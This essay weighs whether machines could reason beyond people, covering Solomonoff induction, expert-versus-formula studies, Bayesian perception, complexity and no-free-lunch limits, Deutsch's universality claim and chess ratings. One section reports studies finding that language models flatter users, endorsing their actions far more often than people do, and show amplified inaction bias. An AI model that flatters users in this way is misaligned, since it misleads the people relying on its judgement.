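Yudkowsky argues in an essay on Read the Sequences that people tend to think of evidence as something they gather to confirm a hunch, and overlook how much they need to single out a hypothesis in the first place. If there are a hundred million possible explanations, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to raise one of them to even odds. Someone who has a good reason to take one explanation seriously has already used most of the evidence needed to identify it. In the screening problem, the psychologist singles out the hypothesis by naming cancer.

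Reasoning from evidence involves finding good hypotheses and weighing them. A machine could be much better than people at weighing hypotheses but no better at finding them.

### An ideal reasoner

Solomonoff induction, proposed by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, is a mathematical ideal that covers both jobs. It treats every computer program that could produce the observations as a hypothesis, and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n). Shorter programs count for more, as simpler environments do in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The method discards each program whose output contradicts the data and bases its predictions on the remaining programs, according to their weights.

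Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, and a 25-bit program does the same for 20 digits and then prints only ones. The shorter program starts with 2^15 = 32,768 times as much weight. Both fit the first 20 digits, so those digits don't change the ratio of their weights, but the 21st digit rules out one of them.

This ideal needs little evidence, as a short argument shows. Suppose that some program of L bits produces the observations exactly, and that the reasoner always predicts whichever next digit has more weight.

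1. The total weight of all the programs starts at no more than 1.
2. Each time the reasoner predicts wrongly, at least half of the remaining weight belonged to programs that it now discards.
3. The total can never fall below 2^(−L), because the true program always keeps its weight.
4. The reasoner can therefore make at most L mistakes, since L halvings bring the total from 1 down to 2^(−L).

If 1,000 bits were enough to describe a world's laws and its starting state, this reasoner would make at most 1,000 wrong predictions about it, however long it watched. No human scientist comes close to that. The exact number depends on the programming language used for the description, because some languages need longer programs than others. Random noise in the observations also weakens the guarantee.

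Nobody can build this reasoner, because it would have to know whether each program will ever print another digit, and no algorithm can decide that in every case. Even exact Bayesian reasoning about an ordinary list of hypotheses can take an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff induction shows how much a perfect reasoner could learn from the evidence, but not how much any real machine could.

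### Yudkowsky's case that people waste evidence

Yudkowsky compares people with this ideal in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Physicists and cryptographers study the pattern for ten years before the next batch arrives. The batches turn out to be something like frames of a film from a universe with different physics, and by the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

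He concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still favour Newton's theory.

The story can't count as evidence, because its author decides what the physicists discover, but it makes a good point about the limit on what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. That limit exists because one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. With four million bits, it allows for far more than any human has ever done, though many people assume it must be close to what humans achieve.

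The claim about the apple is weaker, and the blogger titotal has written a long critique of it. General relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, but a camera with 1,000 rows of pixels measures the apple's position only to about one part in a thousand. Even the cleverest analysis of the frames therefore couldn't distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. Newton's law is also much shorter to write down, so anyone who prefers simple hypotheses would favour it.

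Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees any data, so Yudkowsky would be claiming little if he replied that he only expects the superintelligence to consider relativity. It is harder to say how much evidence the superintelligence would need to prefer relativity to other theories.

Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Speed*, also on Read the Sequences, uses Einstein's work on gravity as an example. Einstein had very few measurements that conflicted with Newton's theory. He started from the idea that someone in a closed room shouldn't be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is accelerating the opposite way, and looked for the simplest law of gravity that had this property and agreed with the rest of physics. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein treated the known laws of physics as evidence about what an unknown law would look like.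 Other physicists with the same evidence could have needed decades of extra measurements, such as of clocks running faster at high altitude, to reach the same equations.

Einstein used slightly more data than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky believes Einstein turned to Mercury's orbit only to check his finished theory, but Einstein had already calculated the orbit's drift in 1913 with an earlier version of the theory and got less than half the observed value. In a letter of November 1915, he listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning that version.

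Yudkowsky also acknowledges a selection effect, since people who guessed right from little evidence are more likely to be remembered than those who guessed wrong. But he thinks Einstein succeeded too many times for it to be luck.

Einstein's success shows that most physicists of his time missed conclusions their evidence supported, but it doesn't show how much he missed himself. His discoveries also took him years, so a machine that did the same for every unsolved problem would need a lot of computing, or a much better way to find hypotheses than checking them one at a time.

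### Experts against simple formulas

For more ordinary predictions, researchers can compare experts with formulas directly by giving both the same facts and waiting to see which is right. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts clearly won in 6 to 16 percent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and access to interviews made experts do worse against them.

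The formulas don't have to be good ones, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. To predict a student's grades, for example, it might put test scores, earlier grades and ratings by other students on a common scale, then add them. Dawes compared human judges with models that weighted every factor equally, and with models whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random, except that each factor had to count in the right direction.

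The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
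| Later ratings of students, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The random weights did at least as well as the average judge every time. Individually, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the best weights.

Judges' inconsistency is part of the explanation. Researchers can estimate how much weight a judge seems to give each piece of evidence, then build a model that uses those weights. The model usually predicts better than the judge it imitates. For the Illinois students, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.50. Dawes and others have suggested that the model keeps the judge's general policy but removes the variation caused by mood, distraction or the previous case.

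In another study Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each sample and then rated how severe the disease was overall. A statistical model could predict how long the patients lived from the recorded features, but the doctors combined those features so poorly that their overall ratings did not predict survival.

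Dawes thinks this is typical, and that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they find. His formulas rely on people to choose the factors, so they show that machines have an advantage in weighing evidence, not in finding hypotheses.

They also show that a lack of computing power isn't always what limits people. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, yet a formula that adds ten numbers outperforms it because the brain can't easily use its capacity for this kind of sum.

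### How well the result has held up in medicine

Later comparisons with doctors are less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 46 comparisons between doctors and formal rules for diagnosing disease. In 36 of them, doctors and rules missed about the same proportion of cases. The rules missed fewer in only two, and they did so by wrongly diagnosing more healthy people.

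*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies of predictions about patients' future health, made by doctors and by formulas. One measure was how often a method gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the problem than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The formulas had a median score of 0.73 and the doctors 0.71. In 124 direct comparisons, the formulas did significantly better in 31 and the doctors in 35.

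The formulas were better calibrated. When risk estimates are well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients rated at a 20 percent risk have the problem. However, only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of all 41 studies had a high risk of bias in their methods.

These reviews may be consistent with Dawes's claim that formulas do better than people when both use the same recorded information, because a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill a patient looks. If that explains the close results, the doctors' extra evidence makes up for a weaker way of combining it. A machine that could also see the patient would then have both the extra evidence and the better way of combining it.

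A machine would have a smaller advantage over a person with good tools. An admissions tutor can set up an equal-weight formula in a spreadsheet in an afternoon, and a doctor can use a risk score. Much of the gain that Grove and Dawes measured is therefore already available without AI, although Dawes complained that institutions rarely took it. To improve on these tools, a machine would also have to be better at choosing which facts to use or at finding patterns that a simple sum can't capture.

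### Where people come close to the ideal

People seem to do much better in other experiments. In *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002), Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see, touch or both. If the two senses make independent random errors, the best estimate weights each sense in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error.

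Suppose that sight has a typical error of 1 millimetre and touch 2 millimetres. The weights are then in the ratio

1/1² : 1/2² = 4 : 1.

If the ridge looks 55 millimetres high and feels 50, the best estimate is 54. Its typical error is about 0.9 millimetres, smaller than the error from sight or touch alone.

Ernst and Banks measured sight and touch separately and used the results to predict how people would combine them. When the researchers made the picture noisier, people relied more on touch, by about as much as the formula predicted. The evidence is strong because the researchers had fixed the formula's numbers before testing the two senses together. But it concerns only how the brain combines information from its senses, and a ruler measures the ridge more accurately than either sight or touch.

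Tom Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) made a similar claim about everyday thinking in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They asked people to predict quantities such as a film's total takings, given its takings so far, or a man's lifespan, given his current age. The best answer depends on how such quantities vary. Most lifespans fall fairly close to the average, so the best guess for a man of 20 or 40 is near the average. Film takings vary enormously, so the best guess is a multiple of the takings so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum calculated the best answers from real statistics, and people's typical answers were close to them for most of the quantities.

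However, the "typical answer" was the median of a large group. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei (2008) showed that a crowd of poorly informed guessers would produce much the same medians. Each guesser in their model remembers only two examples, such as two films, and uses a simple rule to predict from them. Individual guesses are poor, but their errors largely cancel out. The spread of the real answers also fitted this model better than one in which everyone knew the true statistics.

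Griffiths and two other psychologists, Stephan Lewandowsky and Michael Kalish, responded in 2009 with a different experiment. They used each person's answers to generate that person's later questions, which gradually revealed what that person believed about films or lifespans. The results didn't fit the model in which each person remembers only a few examples. Individuals seem to know more than the people in Mozer's model, but the experiment doesn't show how close any one person's predictions come to the best possible.

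Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) raised a broader objection in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. Researchers trying to show that a behaviour is optimal can choose the prior, the model of the evidence and the penalties for different mistakes. With enough freedom to adjust these after seeing the results, they can make almost any behaviour come out as optimal. This objection has much less force against Ernst and Banks, who left themselves little to adjust. Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers seldom check, as Mozer and colleagues did, whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model fits equally well.

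Differences in feedback may explain much of the contrast between these results and those of Dawes. People combine sight and touch all day and find out at once when they misjudge a cup's position. An admissions committee waits years to learn how its students turned out, and never learns about those it rejected. Machines therefore probably have little room to improve on people in combining signals from the senses, and more room in slow judgements with little feedback.

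### Biases as a good use of limited effort

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) defend human reasoning in another way in *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They judge a way of thinking by weighing how good its results are against the time and effort it takes. By this standard, a shortcut that is sometimes wrong can be the best choice for a mind with little time.

One of their examples is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Imagine that someone's first guess is off by 40, that each step of further thought halves the error, and that each unit of error costs one point. If a step of thought costs three points, the best plan is to stop after three steps:

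| Step | Error left | Points gained by the step | Worth three points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |

The final answer is still off by 5, always in the direction of the first guess. The added accuracy from thinking longer wouldn't be worth the extra time, even though the error looks like a bias to an observer.

The same calculation gives a different result for a machine that loses fewer points for each step of thinking. If each step subtracts a hundredth of a point, the best plan is to take 11 steps, which leaves an error of only 0.02. So if human shortcuts are the best ones for a brain's resources, a system with more resources should use better ones. Resource rationality is therefore an argument against calling people foolish, but it gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

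Some human errors seem avoidable even with a human's limited resources. Adding up ten numbers on paper takes a minute, which is little time to spend on a decision about someone's education. If experts could do better with almost no extra effort and don't, there is room for improvement without more resources. Whether or not limited resources explain the errors, the findings favour premise 3. An opponent would have to show that people's conclusions are already close to the best their evidence allows, and the good evidence for that comes mainly from studies of perception.

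More thinking doesn't always help, because it can't create evidence. According to Dawes, a statistical model needs perhaps 15 to 20 cases for each factor before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. Forty patients are enough for only two or three factors, so a machine that learned separate weights for ten symptoms from their files would probably do worse than one that weighted the symptoms equally. It could do better if it had good prior knowledge from similar diseases, which is also evidence.

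### Biases in language models

In his article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor lists freedom from cognitive biases among the advantages of AI. He expects that developers will be able to build systems that choose the best shortcut for each situation, without confirmation bias, overconfidence or a preference for the status quo. Language models are a good test of this because they learn from text written by people who have these biases.

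The results so far are mixed. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Yang Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases, including base-rate neglect and confirmation bias. The models showed human-like biases in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4, the newer and more capable model, was more accurate on problems with a clear mathematical answer but showed stronger biases on questions of preference.

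In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and people the same moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question, for example by asking whether to stop doing something instead of whether to continue.

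The source of these biases matters for Gloor's claim. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely cause. Flattery may be another bias that comes from training. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did. A system that agrees with whoever is asking draws different conclusions from the same facts, which a good reasoner should avoid.

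These studies refute the idea that machines are automatically unbiased. But Gloor was describing what developers could build, which the studies don't rule out. The models they tested are also already out of date, and newer ones may have fewer of these biases or different ones.

Machines have a practical advantage in getting rid of biases. A researcher can put the same question to a model in a thousand different wordings and measure how much the wording changes its answers. This wouldn't work with a person, who, unlike the model, would remember the earlier wordings. The model can also write a short program to apply Bayes' rule instead of relying on its first impression. And a change in training that removes a bias removes it from every copy of the model. But developers can correct only the biases they think to test for, and a model that learned from human writing may share the blind spots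 of the people who design the tests.

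## Mathematical limits on every reasoner

Some objections to superhuman AI come from mathematics and would apply to any reasoner, including a brain. They suggest that AI can't surpass humans only if they put the limit near human ability. Ruling out a perfect reasoner, such as Solomonoff induction, doesn't show that the limit is there.

### Reasoning with many uncertain facts

A doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia may need to consider dozens of connected facts, such as age, smoking, fever and an X-ray. A Bayesian network represents such a problem as a diagram in which each fact is a variable and arrows show which variables affect which others. For each variable, a table gives its probability under every combination of values of the variables that affect it directly.

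The simplest way to find the probability of pneumonia is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit what the doctor has observed. With n unknown yes-or-no variables there are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work.

| Unknown variables | Combinations | Time at a billion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1e9 | 1 second |
| 40 | 1.1e12 | 18 minutes |
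| 50 | 1.1e15 | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2e18 | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3e30 | 40 trillion years |

More computing power helps little. In the 13 days this computer needs for 50 variables, one twice as fast could handle 51, and one a million times as fast could handle 70. Even if premise 2 is correct about machines' computing power, that power might give them only a small advantage on problems like this.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in that class. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) explains that a polynomial-time method for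 one NP-hard problem would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Settling for a rough answer doesn't always help. Someone who answers "50 percent" to every question is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing any smaller fixed margin of error is also NP-hard.

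These proofs concern the worst case. They make it very unlikely that any fast method works on every network, but many networks are easy. For example, 100 yes-or-no variables might form a chain in which each one directly affects only the next. Rain makes the road wet, the wet road slows the traffic, the traffic delays the bus, and so on. A program can work out each variable's probability from the one before it with four multiplications, so it reaches the end of the chain after about 400 multiplications instead of checking 1.3e30 combinations. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximate method for many networks whose tables contain no probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

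Training neural networks is another problem that is hard in theory but often manageable in practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that even for a network with two hidden units and one output, it is NP-hard to decide whether any setting of the connections would classify a given set of examples correctly. Developers can still train networks with hundreds of billions of connections because they don't need a perfect fit and their data are not the hardest possible. But the proof does show that a network's ability to represent good reasoning does not guarantee that training will find the right settings.

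Intractability limits people too. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a common assumption in cognitive science that people can only have abilities a brain can carry out in a realistic time. If people can do an intractable task, either the cases they meet are easy enough for a brain or they accept imperfect answers. A machine can also rely on easy cases or accept imperfect answers.

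When people reason explicitly, they don't seem to be near the point where exponential growth in the computation required would keep machines with far better hardware from doing much better. Working memory holds four or five items, and five yes-or-no facts have 32 combinations. A reasoner that could check a million times as many combinations could handle 25 facts, and an ordinary computer can check every combination of 30 facts in a second. The brain's unconscious judgements may take in far more facts, but they do so through shortcuts, and a machine might have better ones.

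Chess shows that machines can far surpass people even at an intractable problem. The time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, and nobody has solved the game even on the standard board. Chess programs still beat every human player, because they can win by playing better than their opponents without playing perfectly.

### No free lunch

A different objection is that no reasoner can be good at everything. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They considered search algorithms, which try one option after another to find the best, and proved that any two perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In symbols,

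Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are any two algorithms that never try the same option twice, and d is the list of results after m tries. The sum runs over every possible function f that assigns a value to each option, and all of these functions count equally.

Suppose a company can drill at three sites, each of which may or may not have oil, so there are eight possible arrangements. If the company drills at the left and middle sites, it finds oil in six of the eight. It does no better by starting on the left and choosing the second site according to the result. Every plan for drilling at two different sites succeeds in six of the eight, because the result at one site gives no information about the others when all the arrangements are equally likely.

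Real oil fields have patterns, and a driller who knows them can choose a better plan. If geology rules out every arrangement except the four with oil in the middle, drilling there first always finds oil, while drilling on the left first finds it only half the time.

If the no-free-lunch theorems allow people to outperform mice on the problems that actually occur, they also allow machines to outperform people. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often cite the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm can exist. The same reasoning would imply that a person is no better at solving problems than a mouse or a random search, because the theorems average performance over all possible problems.

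Weighting all possible problems equally matters so much because almost all of them have no pattern to learn. Among strings of 1,000 bits, for example, fewer than one in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. The rest are essentially noise, which no reasoner can predict. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world learning problems share a lot of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well.

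The 2011 paper replaces the equal weights with ones that favour simple problems, as Solomonoff's do, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others on average. But *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds that the advantage in search can be quite small for very large problems, because some are simple to describe and still hard to solve. For example, if a lock has a million possible codes and there are no clues, intelligence doesn't help anyone guess the right one, although a machine may be able to try them faster.

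The theorems show that success depends on how well a reasoner's assumptions fit the world, so they don't put a limit near human ability. Human assumptions come largely from evolution, which didn't select for how well they fit quantum mechanics or protein folding. A machine with better assumptions for those subjects could therefore have an advantage.

### A proof that learning to behave like people is intractable

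In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-level AI is intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a computer could therefore think in principle, but they reject the belief that current methods will inevitably produce such a computer soon.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She has to find a program A, no longer than some given limit, such that

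P(A's behaviour in s is human-like) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 out of 100 behaviours are human-like, a random guess succeeds 4 percent of the time, and the program has to succeed only slightly more often. The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

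The proof compares this task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the puzzle pairs a string of n bits with a single bit to predict. Either some short, fast program always predicts that bit correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

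1. Suppose that a fast method exists for Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Give it examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, test the resulting programs on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program does clearly better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task can exist.

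Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that an AI would need astronomical resources to learn to behave like people in situations of real-world complexity. They regard the systems developers can build in the next few decades as "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests. They argue that building language, perception and other abilities separately wouldn't help, because combining them would also be intractable.

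Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the proof's step from human behaviour to the puzzle. The proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people playing chess mostly follow the rules, and the things people see have the regularities of natural images. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the puzzle.

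He applies the proof to other learning tasks to show how much it would rule out. The mathematics does not refer to people, so the same steps would "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a trivial task.

His other comparison is with logic puzzles about whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. These puzzles are intractable in general but easy when every condition involves only two variables, so showing that a particular puzzle is hard requires examining that puzzle.

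Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing to human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ones that scramble a message so that nobody can recover it from the result. But learning becomes easier if the examples include the written steps, and a failure to learn isn't very interesting if they leave out a secret key. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" behaviour and would have to deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behaviour, as those of convolutional networks suit pictures.

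Guerzhoy's criticism is convincing. The theorem holds for learning in general, which computer scientists have known to be intractable since the 1980s, but the proof doesn't show that this result applies to human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions don't fix this, because although they make her task easier in some ways, the proof makes it much harder in another. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

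Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, which is some evidence that such learning is feasible with the right starting point. But evolution supplied their prior, and their success doesn't show that developers can easily find a suitable one.

Even a repaired proof would be about matching human behavior, so it would not settle whether machines can surpass people. A machine that reasons much better than people will often behave differently from them, so it could fail a test of human likeness because of its ability. AlphaGo Zero learned to beat every human player without any examples of human play.

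### Systems too complex to model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue more broadly that people, and the processes that produce intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture. They also emphasise that the world is "non-ergodic", which roughly means that past averages are an unreliable guide to the future.

But people cope with the same unpredictable world without an accurate model of it or of their own brains, so a machine may not need such a model either. Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something that brains do and machines can't. Complexity alone isn't enough, since computers are complex too.

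Brains might do something no computer can reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the usual argument against this, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. If the principle is false, brains might have abilities that computers lack, but reasoning might not depend on them. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that high test scores can reflect leaked questions, badly designed tests or training aimed at the test. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they don't make general AI impossible.

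### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing after whom that principle is partly named, thinks artificial minds are possible but could never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He defended this view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch says that brains are universal in this sense, so speed and memory are their only hardware limits. He argues that people can overcome both, because anyone who builds a faster computer can use the same technology to speed up human thought.

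The astronomer Martin Rees believes that some ideas may be forever beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to grasp them would itself be a kind of computer. If a person lacked the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it. He concludes that people and artificial general intelligences can in principle do all the same kinds of thinking.

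Deutsch also thinks this ability doesn't come in degrees. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he expects AI to arrive through a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and says chatbots could get better at imitating people without coming closer to it. According to The Decoder, he sees human thinking as mainly choosing what to care about, and science as finding a problem, guessing at explanations and criticising them.

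Unlike Turing's result, which is a theorem, the claim that people can understand anything that can be explained is a conjecture. A person with pencil and paper can follow the instructions of any program without understanding what it does. Similarly, someone who followed a proof one symbol at a time might finish without understanding why its conclusion was true.

Patel tests the conjecture against differences between people. He mentions a survey in which between 21 and 24 percent of American adults couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have brain defects. He thinks they lack the right "software", meaning knowledge, interests and habits of thought, much as an English speaker may never care enough to learn Mandarin. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ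 scores, which suggests that genes matter. Deutsch answers that some unmeasured difference in how adults treat children could produce the same pattern. That is possible, but he doesn't identify one.

His remarks about apes matter more for the comparison with machines. He thinks someone could in principle program an ape's brain with a fully human intellect by changing it neuron by neuron. On this view, most of the difference between apes and people is software. Yet no ape has ever done physics, so two brains whose hardware could support the same thoughts can still differ enormously in what they achieve.

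Deutsch can reply that people have already made the jump and that no further one exists. Even so, differences in speed and memory can decide whether someone solves a problem at all. He himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible trips. A person checking one a second would need almost two billion years, while a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years. A method from 1962 reduces the work to roughly 400 million steps, which would take the person 13 years at one step a second and the computer less than a second.

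Memory and learning speed matter in the same way. Nobody lives long enough to read all of a large language model's training text. A person could read any single page, but might never make a discovery that depended on connecting facts scattered across all of them. Nor could anyone master a theory that took 200 years to learn, even if each step was ordinary. One reply to Deutsch in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* therefore argues that limits of quantity become limits of quality. It adds that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and can run any program, whereas nobody can wipe and reload a human brain.

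Deutsch answers that people can add hardware to their brains. Patel doubts that this would be easy, and nobody can yet connect a brain to a computer well enough to make it think a thousand times faster. Even if people could keep up this way, the unaided brain would no longer set the limit. Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with machines outperforming the most capable people in most subjects. It implies that a patient person with enough paper and time, even if that meant centuries, could follow the machines' reasoning.

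### Diminishing returns

Perhaps there is no fixed barrier, but each gain in intelligence is less useful than the last. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually* contrasts AI's impressive abilities with the gradual change it has brought so far. Some people attribute the slow pace to government rules and other bottlenecks. Others, including François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

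An argument from diminishing returns to a ceiling near human ability needs several steps, and mathematics supports only some of them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| On a task with a highest possible score, nobody can exceed that score | True by definition |
| In an endless series of improvements towards that score, the gains must shrink towards zero | Theorem |
| The tasks that matter most have a highest possible score | True of some tasks, false of others |
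| People are already close to it | Conjecture |

Mathematics has no highest score, because there are always theorems with longer proofs. For tasks that do have one, the theorem doesn't determine how soon the gains become small. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing halves a reasoner's errors. If people get 40 percent of the answers wrong, a millionfold increase would reduce that to about 0.6 percent, but if they get only 1 percent wrong, it would remove less than one percentage point. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so only measurements on real tasks can show which is closer to the truth.

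Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling. In the Bayesian network example, each doubling of computing power lets a machine handle only one more variable, but the total keeps growing for as long as the machine's owner can afford to double the hardware.

A small gain in accuracy on each step can matter a great deal in a long piece of work. If a reasoner gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 100-step argument without an error about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so about 90 percent of the time, though its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point.

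## Where better reasoning stops improving results

Premise 4 is that gains in compute, methods or the use of evidence improve results across domains. It fails wherever people have reached the task ceiling, the best result any reasoner could achieve.

In many tasks, better reasoning improves results only up to a point, though mathematics as a whole has no such limit. The reasons vary. Once a restaurant bill has been added up correctly, the total can't be improved. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than about half the time, because the outcome is random, and even the cleverest detective can't identify a burglar without clues.

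Premise 4 is in serious trouble only if people are already close to the ceiling on most of the tasks that matter.

### How far the best chess player is from perfect play

Vinding uses chess to argue that people may be close to the best possible performance. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A beginner has about 800 points, an expert has 2,000 to 2,199, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible program would have about 3,600. By these figures, perfect play is about as far above Carlsen's record as that record is above an expert's rating, and a beginner is much further below Carlsen. Vinding thinks many complex skills follow this pattern, especially those that people evolved to be good at, such as dealing with one another.

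The gap looks much bigger in terms of results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The gap between 3,600 and 2,882 is 718, so Carlsen's share would be

1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) = 1 / (1 + 62.4) ≈ 0.016.

Against an opponent rated 718 points higher, Carlsen could expect roughly three draws and 97 losses in 100 games. Someone who loses that often isn't close to perfection in any sense that affects results, even though the gap is much smaller than the 2,082 points between Carlsen and a beginner.

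Perfect play might also be rated above 3,600. By 2025, volunteers who test chess programs against one another rated the strongest at about 3,600 or more, and the programs were still improving. But these ratings aren't directly comparable with Carlsen's, because they come from games between programs.

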